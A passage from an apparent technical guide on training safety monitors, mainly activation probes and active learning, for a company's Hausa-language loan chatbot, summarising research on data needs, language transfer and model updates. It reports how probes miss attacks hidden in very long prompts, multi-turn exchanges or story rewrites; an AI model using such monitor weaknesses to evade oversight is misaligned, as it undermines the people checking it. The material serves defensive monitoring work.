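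The NVIDIA pipeline classed about three quarters of its English examples as general. This figure does not measure how much of the harm in Hausa translated English data covers, because it leaves out every Hausa harm with no English counterpart. Translation cannot produce a local slur, a taboo or a code word for a fraud if no English example contains anything like it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their adaptation step has this limit, since it edits English text and uses a fixed list of harm categories.

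Examples of harmless uses of local words are just as hard to obtain. Sabadin and colleagues cite an earlier English test in which four hate-speech detectors correctly allowed only 18% to 40% of messages that used a slur in solidarity. The same detectors handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data included many examples of it. A Hausa monitor similarly needs training examples that use scammers' words in their ordinary senses.

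The company can therefore translate its English scams and honest loan questions for training, and pay Hausa speakers to write messages with the local frauds and code words that the English data lacks, each paired with a harmless message that uses the same words. The test messages should come from real Hausa chats, because a translated test would lack the same local terms as the translated training data and could not show that the monitor misses them.

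## Experiments with activation probes in new domains and tasks

The guard models described so far were trained on tens of thousands of examples or more. An activation probe can come close to its best performance with about a hundred examples, at least for some tasks, so a company could afford training data for many contexts. The number needed depends mainly on what the probe has to detect. Probes that do well on familiar messages can fail on longer messages, in other languages or after an update to the monitored model.

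### How a probe learns from a few examples

The averaging probe introduced earlier gives a message the score p = σ(w · x̄ + b), where x̄ is the average of the activations over all its tokens. To train the probe, developers run labelled messages through the monitored model and record its activations at one layer (one of the successive stages of its computation). They leave the model itself unchanged and adjust only w and b, so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the examples:

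loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Here y is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. A harmful message has a loss of 0.11 if the probe scores it 0.9 and 2.30 if the probe scores it 0.1, so confident mistakes influence the weights most.

A probe needs few examples because the monitored model has already learned to represent what a text means. The probe only has to learn from the labels which direction in the activations separates harmful messages from harmless ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) monitored Llama 3.3 70B, which has 8,192 activations per token at each layer. A linear probe on that model learns 8,193 parameters, whereas fine-tuning a guard model can change billions.

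A hundred examples are far too few to determine even 8,193 numbers. Many sets of weights separate the training examples perfectly, and some rely on words that merely happen to accompany harm. Developers reduce this risk by penalising large weights and by stopping training when results on a separate set of examples no longer improve. These precautions don't always work. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe to recognise situations with serious consequences, and it flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors. When they removed the word "emergency", it no longer did.

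### Eighty examples for some concepts, several hundred for others

Checkervarty measured how many examples probes need for three concepts. High-stakes probes detect situations where a mistake could do serious harm, harmful-reply probes detect answers that could hurt someone, and instruction probes detect whether an answer does what the user asked. Each concept had four to six test sets from different sources, for a total of 14 sets and 6,462 conversations. The high-stakes sets contain chatbot conversations, medical transcriptions, doctor-patient dialogues, and records of an AI using tools.

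Four language models wrote the training conversations from a prompt describing the kinds of conversation in the tests. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma 3 27B with 10 to 590 of these conversations, half from each class, usually using eight different samples of each size. The table gives AUROC averaged over the test sets and the four models that wrote the conversations.

| Training examples | 10 | 30 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 |
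|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Instruction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

With 80 examples, the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes were within 0.03 of their final scores. The instruction probes were still 0.13 below theirs, and with two of the four writing models they were still improving at 590 examples. High-stakes probes also needed fewer examples than instruction probes on three smaller monitored models, and instruction probes did not work on the smallest of these.

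Adding more synthetic examples doesn't bring a probe to the level it can reach with real ones. Probes trained on conversations from the test sources reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts. For instruction following, 300 real conversations gave an AUROC of 0.97, while 590 synthetic ones gave between 0.71 and 0.93, depending on which model wrote them. The model whose examples trained the best probe for one concept was not necessarily the best for another.

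Describing the expected traffic in the prompt can replace many examples, although it made almost no difference for harmful replies. Instruction probes reached an average AUROC of 0.71 with 590 conversations when the prompt only defined the concept and gave one example, and with 80 when it described the test conversations. The company should therefore ask the people who built the loan tool what farmers' conversations look like before generating data for it.

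The training sizes in the table do not include all the labels used. Checkervarty decided when to stop training each probe by checking it on separate real conversations (1,908 for high-stakes, 290 for harmful replies and 404 for instructions). A probe trained on 80 examples also depended on hundreds of other labels, not counting the 866 to 4,408 test labels per concept. Language models supplied or confirmed these labels, and people checked only some of them.

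### How far one kind of conversation covers another

Instruction following might simply be harder to learn than the other concepts. To test this, Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ),

where A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level that the curve approaches and k is its steepness. When n equals m, the probe has made half of its total improvement, so m is the half-gain size. The concept and the test set together explained 42% to 45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale). The writing model, the monitored model and the detail of the prompt together explained less than 10%.

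Checkervarty then trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the same kind. The median half-gain size was between 7 and 17 examples for every concept, so a single kind of instruction failure was not much harder to learn than a single kind of high-stakes situation. The large difference between concepts appeared when the training set mixed several kinds of conversation. Each cell below gives the figure for synthetic examples first, then the figure for real ones.

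| | Half-gain size, own kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Share of gain left without the own kind | Transfer AUROC (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 / 12 | 8 / 16 | 95% / 95% | 0.98 / 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 7 / 9 | 18 / 20 | 90% / 76% | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| Instruction | 11 / 17 | 117 / 75 | 67% / 51% | 0.80 / 0.59 |

The transfer AUROC, T, measures how well a probe trained on one kind of data classifies the other kinds. A high-stakes probe trained only on synthetic doctor–patient dialogues classified the other kinds of synthetic data almost perfectly. An instruction probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusals was near chance on every other kind of failure, such as contradicting a document the user supplied.

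This explains why mixed instruction data is less efficient. A hundred examples spread over six kinds include only about 17 of each. If the other 83 don't help the probe with a given kind, the set has to be six times as large. Checkervarty calculates that this lack of coverage accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other two concepts when the examples are synthetic, and 66% when they are real.

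For the company's loan tool, the amount of new data needed could depend on what the probe detects. A probe that detects requests for help with scams may need few new examples, because the intention to deceive is the same as in open chat. A probe that checks whether the tool's advice agrees with the lender's written terms is closer to instruction following. Examples in which the tool ignores a question may do little to help that probe detect a misquoted interest rate.

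### Budgeting for ten kinds

Checkervarty turned T into a rough guide to how much training data a new concept needs. Let R be the half-gain size of the mixed set divided by that of a single kind. If the K kinds cover one another fully, T is 1 and R is 1. If they don't help one another at all, T is 0.5 (guessing) and R is K. A straight line between these two points gives

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

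For ten kinds, R is 1 + 2 × 9 × 0.02, or about 1.4, when T is 0.98, and 4.6 when T is 0.80. Multiplying R by the 7 to 17 examples for a single kind gives a half-gain size of about 10 to 23 examples when T is 0.98 and 32 to 78 when T is 0.80.

A usable monitor needs more than half of the possible improvement. In the fitted formula, reaching 90% of the improvement takes 9^(1/k) times the half-gain size, or three times as many examples if k is 2 and nine times as many if k is 1. With k at 1, the ten kinds would need roughly 90 to 210 examples at a T of 0.98 and 290 to 700 at a T of 0.80. Even then, the probe may level off well below the score it could reach with real data.

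Checkervarty checked the rule only on concepts with four or six kinds, so applying it to ten is an extrapolation. The rule's estimate was within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of 14 test sets with real conversations and 8 of 13 with synthetic ones. Some errors were much larger. For a test set in which the AI repeats its first answer after the user asks a second question, the rule gave 3.1, but the measured R was 32. T ranks concepts better than it ranks the test sets within one concept.

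An advantage of the rule is that developers can measure T on synthetic data before they have any traffic. The company could list ten kinds of loan conversation, generate a few dozen examples of each, train the probe on one kind at a time and test how well it classifies the other nine. The company should be more careful about treating ten languages as ten kinds, because Checkervarty did not test that.

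### Working with one to ten harmful examples

When a new kind of fraud appears, developers may have only a few real cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples, which were either spam emails or dishonest answers by a language model. They compared training sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples to sets with many more negatives (1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers).

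Extra negative examples helped when positive ones were scarce. Across the five best probe designs, they raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. The benefit also generalised poorly to text-message spam, where AUROC rose by 0.01 but recall fell by 3 percentage points.

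This is convenient for monitoring because harmless messages take almost no work to collect, whereas finding scams takes far more. At a prevalence of 0.16%, a random sample of 1,750 messages contains only about three scams, so the company could label the whole sample harmless without reviewing it and get only a few labels wrong.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write new spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives with this synthetic spam raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Generating ten or twenty times as many lowered performance, apparently because the probes began to learn GPT-4o mini's style. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical.

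These tests don't fully support the word "reliable" in the title. The test sets were half positive and half negative, so the results don't show how precise the probes would be where harm is rare. The researchers also removed examples for which the monitored model could not give the right answer. Spam is an easy concept for current models, so probes for subtler misconduct may need more examples.

### Adding real messages from the deployment

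A few dozen real messages can improve a probe trained only on synthetic ones. McKenzie and colleagues first trained probes on high-stakes and low-stakes situations written by GPT-4o. On test sets from other sources, their probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

The researchers then trained the probes further on labelled samples from the same sources as the test data, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 samples clearly improved the results, and with more samples the probes outperformed Llama 3.3 70B as a prompted classifier. The synthetic data still helped when 256 real samples were used, but by a smaller margin. GPT-4o had labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes,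 although the researchers found that people largely agreed with its labels.

The method needs only 32 labelled loan conversations, but 16 of them would have to be scams. At a prevalence of 0.16%, finding 16 scams by random sampling would take 10,000 labels. The method is therefore most attractive for things that occur often, such as medical or financial questions with serious consequences.

Training data can also differ from real use because the monitored model did not write it. Researchers call such data off-policy. This difference matters most for probes that read the model's answers. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) studied several ways of generating off-policy data. According to Checkervarty, they found that the choice of method matters most for behaviours defined by the intent behind an answer, and less for those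 visible in its wording. They also concluded that closing a gap between domains may require much more varied training data.

Before collecting real samples, the company has to decide whether the labels should describe the request or the reply. In an example from *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refuses. A probe trained to detect harmful requests gave the message a score of 0.998, while a probe trained to predict unsafe replies gave it 0.069. Both were right, because the request was harmful but the reply was safe. The reply probe read only the request, but its training labels, which language models had assigned, described how Llama had answered. Its AUROC was 0.98 on Llama and 0.89 to 0.94 on three other models.

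### Long prompts and disguised attacks

Kramár and colleagues tested many kinds of change in the input, but only for cyberattacks. The averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts because it averages over all tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes only one nine-thousandth of the average.

One remedy was to train on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. It missed 88% of the long attacks when trained only on shorter inputs, and 1% when trained on long prompts too. Adding the long prompts made training take 22 times the computing resources, because the activations for so many tokens did not fit in the processors' memory.

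A better probe design achieved nearly the same result without any long training examples. The probe computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower an attack's score. It missed 3% of the long attacks. But a longer prompt is also more likely to contain a harmless passage that scores high. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The researchers had set its threshold on data without long prompts, which couldn't reveal this fault. Developers who use the better design can therefore do without long training examples, but they still need long test examples. The company would need some too if farmers started pasting whole loan contracts into the tool.

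The window-based probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, although its training data included such attacks, and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work broadly. The cascade described earlier, which passes fewer than 10% of messages to a language model, also helped, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every message.

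### Probes in other languages

Few probe experiments include low-resource languages, and the results depend heavily on which harmless examples the researchers choose. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic messages in one language and tested them in another, using English, French, German and Hindi. Changing the language did not significantly affect accuracy. But all four languages have plenty of digital text, and GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test messages.

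*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tested English-trained probes in nine other languages. In the easy version, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions unrelated to the harmful ones. The hard version used XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble its harmful ones, much as a question about killing a computer process resembles one about killing a person. The researchers machine-translated the 450 English prompts in each version. The table shows AUROC for some of the languages, with probes on Qwen2.5 7B.

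| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Hard harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

An English probe worked almost perfectly in Amharic on the easy test but was barely better than guessing on the hard one, so a developer who ran only the easy test would overestimate it. Results were much the same on Aya Expanse, a second model. Honest questions about loan fees are hard negatives for a scam probe, so the company should include them in any Hausa test.

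Poor translation may explain part of the loss. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese had nearly the same similarity score, but AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and 0.02 in Vietnamese, so general translation quality can't be the whole explanation. However, the score counts matching sequences of letters, so it can stay high when the translation changes the one word that made a prompt harmless. The models also split words in some languages into many small tokens, which may weaken the signal, but nine languages are too few to separate this effect from that of a general shortage of training text.

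A few labels in the new language can correct a badly placed threshold. Balani and Panda describe a study by Aziz and colleagues in which models refused 88% of harmful prompts in English but only 44% in low-resource languages, although the models' activations still separated harmful prompts from clearly harmless ones. Resetting the threshold with a few examples in the target language restored many of the refusals. A new threshold helps less when the probe ranks harmless messages above harmful ones, as it often did on the hard prompts in Amharic.

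Labels in one low-resource language sometimes help in others. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested classifiers that used data from high-resource languages plus a few examples from one low-resource language. On Gemma, the average F1 was 0.912 in the language of the added examples and 0.908 in other low-resource languages. The figures were 0.843 and 0.792 on Qwen, and 0.804 and 0.628 on Llama. The company might therefore need labels in only one or two of its low-resource languages with Gemma, but would probably need some in each with Llama.

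If the coverage rule did hold for languages, the results of Balani and Panda's hard test would imply large budgets for labelled data. With ten languages, Swahili's AUROC of 0.79 would give an R of 4.8. Amharic's AUROC of 0.56 would give an R of 8.9, which is close to needing separate training data for every language. On the easy test, R would be below 1.5 for both.

Messages that mix languages may need their own labelled examples. Li and colleagues tested a harm probe on requests that switched between languages, and it scored near chance. Retraining the probe on ten languages lowered its average AUROC by 0.006. Adding labelled messages in Hausa and in English may therefore barely improve a probe's performance on messages that combine the two. The company would have to test whether mixed training examples work better.

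### When an update makes a probe stale

A probe is fitted to the activations of one version of a model, and an update can change those activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. Combining these updates with different monitors, layers and training samples gave 2,520 cases.

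Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases for any type of quantization. Fine-tuning through small sets of additional weights caused such a drop in 43% to 54% of cases, and in 14% it left the probe with an AUROC below 0.70. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that the model should refuse.

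AUROC understates how much performance drops at a strict threshold. For high-stakes probes, the median loss of AUROC was 0.014, but the median loss of recall at a false positive rate of 1% was 12 percentage points. A company that accepts an update because AUROC has barely changed could miss many more cases than before.

Some old labels remain usable after the model is updated. If a probe reads users' requests, each label describes the request and stays valid, so the company can run its stored messages through the new version and retrain the probe. Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Probes that judge or predict the model's own replies take more work to maintain, because the new version writes different replies, which somebody has to label.

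Duan also found a repair that requires no labels. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions and fits a transformation, A, that turns the new activations, x, back into approximations of the old ones. The developer then applies the old probe to A · x instead of x. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard for success was lenient, since a probe only had to recover half of its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70, but most results were much better. Probes for harmful requests, for example, returned to a typical AUROC of about 0.95, the same as before the update. The method requires activations from the old version, so the developer should save them for a set of prompts before replacing a model.

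Some probes still work without repair after more extensive retraining of the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. The researchers trained the probes on a base model, then tested them on the chat and reasoning models made from it. AUROC stayed similar on both later versions, although the direction that signals harm had rotated by up to 35 degrees. This is less surprising given that the cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so a shift along the new direction still moves the old probe's score by 82% as much as before.

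The same probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another. The company should at least compare the share of messages flagged before and after every update, as it would when adding a language.

### Moving a probe to a different model

If a company switches to another developer's model, its old probe weights don't carry over to the new model's activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that ordinary probes performed at chance when the researchers moved them between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, even though both models have the same number of layers and activations.

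The researchers' solution describes each message by how it relates to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. For message x and anchor aᵢ, they compute the angle

θᵢ = arccos( g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (|g(x)| |g(aᵢ)|) ),

where g joins the activations from all layers into one long list. With 600 anchors, every message becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. A developer trains the probe on these angles in the old model, runs the same anchors through the new model without labelling anything, and applies the probe unchanged.

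The moved probes were tested on groups of tasks that included quiz questions and mathematics. In each group, they kept on average at least 85% of the margin by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5, the score for guessing. For detecting unsafe replies to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, probes trained and tested on the same model had an AUROC of 0.95, and moved probes had 0.86. Llama Guard 3 had labelled the replies, so these scores measure agreement with another monitor.

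Results varied much more for models from families that the researchers had not used to develop the probes. On the same prompts, AUROC was 0.79 for OLMo 3, 0.63 for Gemma 3 and 0.58 for GPT-OSS 20B. These estimates are very uncertain because the newer models gave unsafe replies to only 1% to 5% of the prompts, or about 2 to 10 in a test set of 200. When both the model and the source of the prompts changed, AUROC was 0.65 in one direction and 0.80 in the other. A company that changed its model and launched the loan tool at the same time could start with a probe moved from its old model, but it would need labelled loan conversations from the new model to find out whether the probe worked.

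## Experiments that choose which examples people label

Finding even a few scams for training can take labelling thousands of randomly chosen messages. Active learning is meant to shorten that search by using the current classifier to select which messages people label next. The reported reduction in labels needed, compared with random sampling, ranges from almost nothing to about four fifths.

### The loop and its selection rules

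The company could run active learning on its Hausa traffic as follows:

1. People label a small starting set of 20 or 30 messages.
2. The company trains the monitor on these labels.
3. The monitor scores a large pool of unlabelled messages.
4. A selection rule picks a batch of about 50 messages from the pool.
5. People label the batch. The company adds it to the training set, retrains the monitor and goes back to step 3.

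The loop ends when the money runs out or when results on separate test labels stop improving.

The most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the messages the monitor is least sure about. If the monitor gives a message the score p, its uncertainty is

u = 1 − max(p, 1 − p).

A message with a score of 0.48 has an uncertainty of 0.48, while one with a score of 0.97 has an uncertainty of 0.03. The rule therefore picks the messages with scores closest to 0.5. Because similar messages get similar scores, it can pick many that are nearly identical. If a gang sends 300 versions of one fertiliser offer and the monitor scores them all near 0.5, the whole batch chosen for labelling may consist of that offer.

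Diversity sampling avoids this by picking messages that differ from one another and from those already labelled. It usually does so by comparing the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent the messages. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that Google has used to reduce the number of reviews. The system groups similar ads, has a language model review one ad from each group and applies the decision to the rest of the group.

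Another rule is to train several classifiers and pick the messages they disagree on. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses disagreement to add synthetic examples near the difficult boundaries of a safety policy.

Certainty sampling picks the messages with the highest scores. Labelling them provides less information about borderline cases, but far more of them are harmful, so researchers have used it to find hateful Nigerian tweets. In an earlier example, one in 12 flagged messages was a scam, compared with one in 1,000 random messages.

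### What choosing can save in theory

Suppose every message has a position on a line from 0 to 1, where messages above an unknown threshold are scams and messages below it are honest. If the company labels random messages, it learns only that the threshold lies between the highest honest message and the lowest scam it has labelled. After n labels, the nearest labelled message on each side of the threshold is about 1/n away on average, so locating the threshold to within 1% takes about 100 labels.

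If the company can choose which messages to label, it labels the one at 0.5 first. If that message is a scam, the threshold must be lower, and the company labels the message at 0.25 next. Each label halves the interval that can contain the threshold, so after k labels the interval's length is 1/2ᵏ. Seven labels reduce it to 1/128, which is less than 1%. For a precision of 0.1%, the company would need about 1,000 random labels or 10 chosen ones.

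This method depends on every label being right. If annotators mislabel one message in ten, the chance that all seven labels are right is 0.9⁷, or 48%, and a single mistake permanently sends the search into the wrong half. The company can correct for careless mistakes by having five people label each message and taking the majority. The search then succeeds 94% of the time but needs 35 judgements instead of seven.

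Majority votes help much less when annotators disagree about what counts as harmful, and annotators disagree most about borderline messages. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), six people labelled German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. Pairs of annotators agreed on over 90% of comments about clear-cut topics but on only 56% to 69% of those about contested ones.

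Suppose the chance that an annotator calls a message a scam is 50% at the threshold, 51% at 0.01 above it and 60% at 0.1 above it. To be 95% confident that a message lies above the threshold, the company needs about 96 judgements (1.96² × 0.25/0.1²) if the message is 0.1 above it, and about 9,600 if it is 0.01 above. Choosing which messages to label can still beat labelling at random, but the number of labels now grows with the square of the precision instead of its logarithm. Uncertainty sampling also selects the messages on which people disagree.

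The savings are also smaller when harm is rare. Suppose scams occupy only 0.16% of the line's length. The company can't start halving until it has labelled a message in that stretch. If it labels messages at even intervals, it needs up to 625 labels to find the first scam, and about 310 on average. Finding both ends of the stretch to within 1% of its length then takes only 14 more. Most of the savings must therefore come from a clue about where to look, which in active learning is usually the monitor's own score.

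### Early results on moderation and abuse

OpenAI used active learning for its moderation classifier because some kinds of harm almost never appeared in random samples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, people would have to label on average about 2,500 random prompts to find one example of self-harm, and about 5,900 to find one hateful threat.

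Markov and colleagues' system drew some messages at random, some from those with high scores and some from those with scores near 0.5. The random sample kept part of the data similar to live traffic. They report that active learning found up to 22 times as many undesired examples and improved performance on rare categories by up to ten times. If the full 22-fold gain applied to self-harm, annotators would find one case in about 114 messages.

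Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, measured how many labels an abusive-language classifier needs. They built pools of 20,000 examples from labelled Wikipedia comments and tweets, with 50%, 10% or 5% abuse. They hid the labels and revealed each one only when the active-learning loop selected that example. Starting from 20 examples found with keywords, a small pre-trained language model reached 90% of the best score from training on the full data after 170 to 300 labels.

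The drop from 20,000 labels to 170 mostly reflects how quickly a pre-trained model learns. On the Wikipedia pools with 10% and 5% abuse, uncertainty sampling needed 170 and 220 labels, 100 to 150 fewer than random sampling. Random sampling would therefore have needed roughly 270 to 370 labels to reach the same score, which is still far below 20,000. Uncertainty sampling made a useful but much smaller difference, reducing the labels needed by a third to a half.

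Choosing which examples to label helped more when abuse was rarer, because the selection favoured abusive examples and so made the training set more balanced. With 5% abuse on Wikipedia, a model trained on at most 2,000 chosen examples had a macro F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for one trained on all 20,000. But 5% is about 30 times the prevalence in the Nigerian data, which is 0.16%. At that rate, a pool of 20,000 would contain only 32 harmful examples. Kirk and colleagues also warn that most of the abuse in their datasets is explicit, which may make it easier to learn from a few examples.

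Chosen data can also become less useful when the company changes its classifier, because the loop selects examples that are informative for one model and a successor may have different weaknesses. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, found that training a successor on such data did not consistently work better than training it on random data. They also note that a team can't try several selection rules and keep the best, because each trial would use up labels. The problem of changing classifiers matters for activation probes, which developers may have to retrain after every update to the monitored model. A company that expects several updates has a reason to spend part of its labelling budget on random messages.

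### A few hundred expert labels at Google

In August 2025, Google reported that active learning could cut the training data needed to detect unsafe ads by a factor of up to 10,000. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, joejoe1313's summary of the Google report of the same title, describes the method. First, a language model labels a large pool of ads with few or no examples to guide it. Clustering then finds regions where ads labelled safe and ads labelled unsafe overlap. Experts label ads from these regions, and Google fine-tunes the model on their labels. The process repeats until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

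Google measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a model and an expert each call 5% of ads unsafe. They would agree on 90.5% of ads by chance. If they actually agree on 96%, κ is only 0.055/0.095, or 0.58.

The experiments replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds. This reduced the number of labels by a factor of roughly 220 to 400; the factor of 10,000 comes from Google's production systems. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with experts was 55% to 65% higher after training on the expert labels than after training on the crowd labels. A model with 1.8 billion parameters did about equally well with either dataset.

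These results don't show how much the choice of ads contributed, because Google changed the labellers at the same time. To separate the two effects, Google would have needed to train two more models, one on a few hundred expert labels for random ads and one on crowd labels for the chosen ads. Experts also set the standard for the test, so a model trained on their labels has an advantage however the ads are selected. According to thenote.app's summary, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, the loop uses expert labels for both fine-tuning and evaluation. The agreement scores may therefore reflect performance on difficult ads better than on ordinary ones.

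Better labels probably account for a large part of the improvement. *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, 2023) compared image classifiers trained on labels from the people who defined a concept with classifiers trained on crowd labels. The definers' labels helped more when the concept was subtle or difficult, and policies on unsafe ads include many subtle cases.

*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Google project in which label quality mattered. The team wanted to detect ads that are offensive only in response to a particular search, such as a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for graduation dresses for eight-year-olds. Such pairs are rare, and raters disagreed about the borderline ones. The team found that noisy, scarce labels were the main limit on its first classifier, and that larger versions often just became more confident in their mistakes.

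To find more examples, Kumar and colleagues built a graph that connected ads with similar images or landing pages. They started from ads that people had labelled offensive and spread the label along the connections. They then used ads whose resulting score was above a threshold to find borderline pairs of searches and ads. People labelled several thousand of these pairs to train a large "teacher" model, which then labelled millions of mined examples to train a fast "student" model.

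In a live test, the student reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% at the same false positive rate. The pairs were judged by another Gemini model, which had agreed with a panel of policy experts more often than individual specialists had. The reduction reflects the teacher, the student's design and the machine labels as well as the search for examples. Still, the graph has an advantage for rare harms because it can find ads that the current classifier scores as harmless, provided they resemble a known case. The company could similarly look for Hausa messages that share a phone number or payment account with a confirmed scam.

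### Newer comparisons with random sampling

In *LLM on a Budget*, Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, compared training classifiers on chosen and random examples. In both cases, a language model with 27 billion parameters labelled public comments by the type of person or organisation that wrote them, and smaller classifiers were trained on its labels. To choose examples, the economists went through the comments in random order and selected each one with a probability equal to the classifier's uncertainty about it, so even confidently classified comments had some chance of selection. The table shows how many labels three classifiers needed to reach 90% accuracy.

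| Classifier | Chosen labels | Random labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 875 | 2,075 | 58% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 2,250 | more than 6,275 | at least 64% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1,825 | more than 6,275 | at least 71% |

DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, needed only 10% to 20% fewer labels when the examples were chosen rather than random. Luccioli and colleagues suggest that it already learns well from random examples and that its scores are a poor guide to its uncertainty. They trained it only once, so the exact figure is unreliable. For random forests, another type of classifier, choosing examples made almost no difference to accuracy but helped with rare categories. Reaching 80% balanced accuracy took 1,200 chosen labels, compared with more than 6,275 random ones.

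The first two classifiers in the table classify each text from a fixed list of numbers, much as an activation probe does, while DistilBERT is closer to a guard model. Active learning might therefore save a larger share of labels for probes than for guard models. However, probes often need only about a hundred training examples, so even a large percentage saving may amount to a few dozen labels.

Hakimi and colleagues found that no selection rule reliably beat random sampling with pre-trained classifiers. They tested four rules, two based on uncertainty and two on diversity, with four classifiers and up to 530 labels each. Uncertainty sampling raised the final macro F1, averaged over the classifiers, from 0.69 to 0.71 with human labels. The gain was less than one point with labels from GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5.

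In this experiment, Llama 3.3 70B had already filtered 277,902 comments down to the 25,974 about immigration, of which GPT-5.2 labelled 22% as hostile. If the filter missed no hostile comments, only about 2% of the original comments were hostile, so filtering made them about ten times as common. Hakimi and colleagues caution that active learning may help more with an unfiltered pool.

The filter may also have missed some hostile comments. GPT-5.2 found none in a sample of 500 that Llama had excluded, but if we treat the sample as random, up to 0.6% of the excluded comments could still be hostile by the rule of three. That would be about 1,500 comments, compared with the 5,651 that GPT-5.2 found among those the filter kept.

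Once machine labels are cheap, the company can label a whole pool instead of choosing examples from it. In the same study, classifiers trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 scored higher than those trained on 3,800 human labels in three of four cases, at about a tenth of the cost. But the classifiers trained on machine labels were more confident when they were wrong, with 11% to 30% of their errors having a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. Uncertainty sampling would rarely send such errors to people, so a company that starts with machine labels should also have people check some high-confidence messages.

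Practitioners still consider active learning useful. In late 2024 and early 2025, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 language-processing researchers and practitioners for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, partly to find out whether language models had made the method obsolete. Among the 138 who had experienced a shortage of labelled data, 94% said it was still a limiting factor, and 75% said so for certain languages. Only 30% thought synthetic data was viable for their own tasks.

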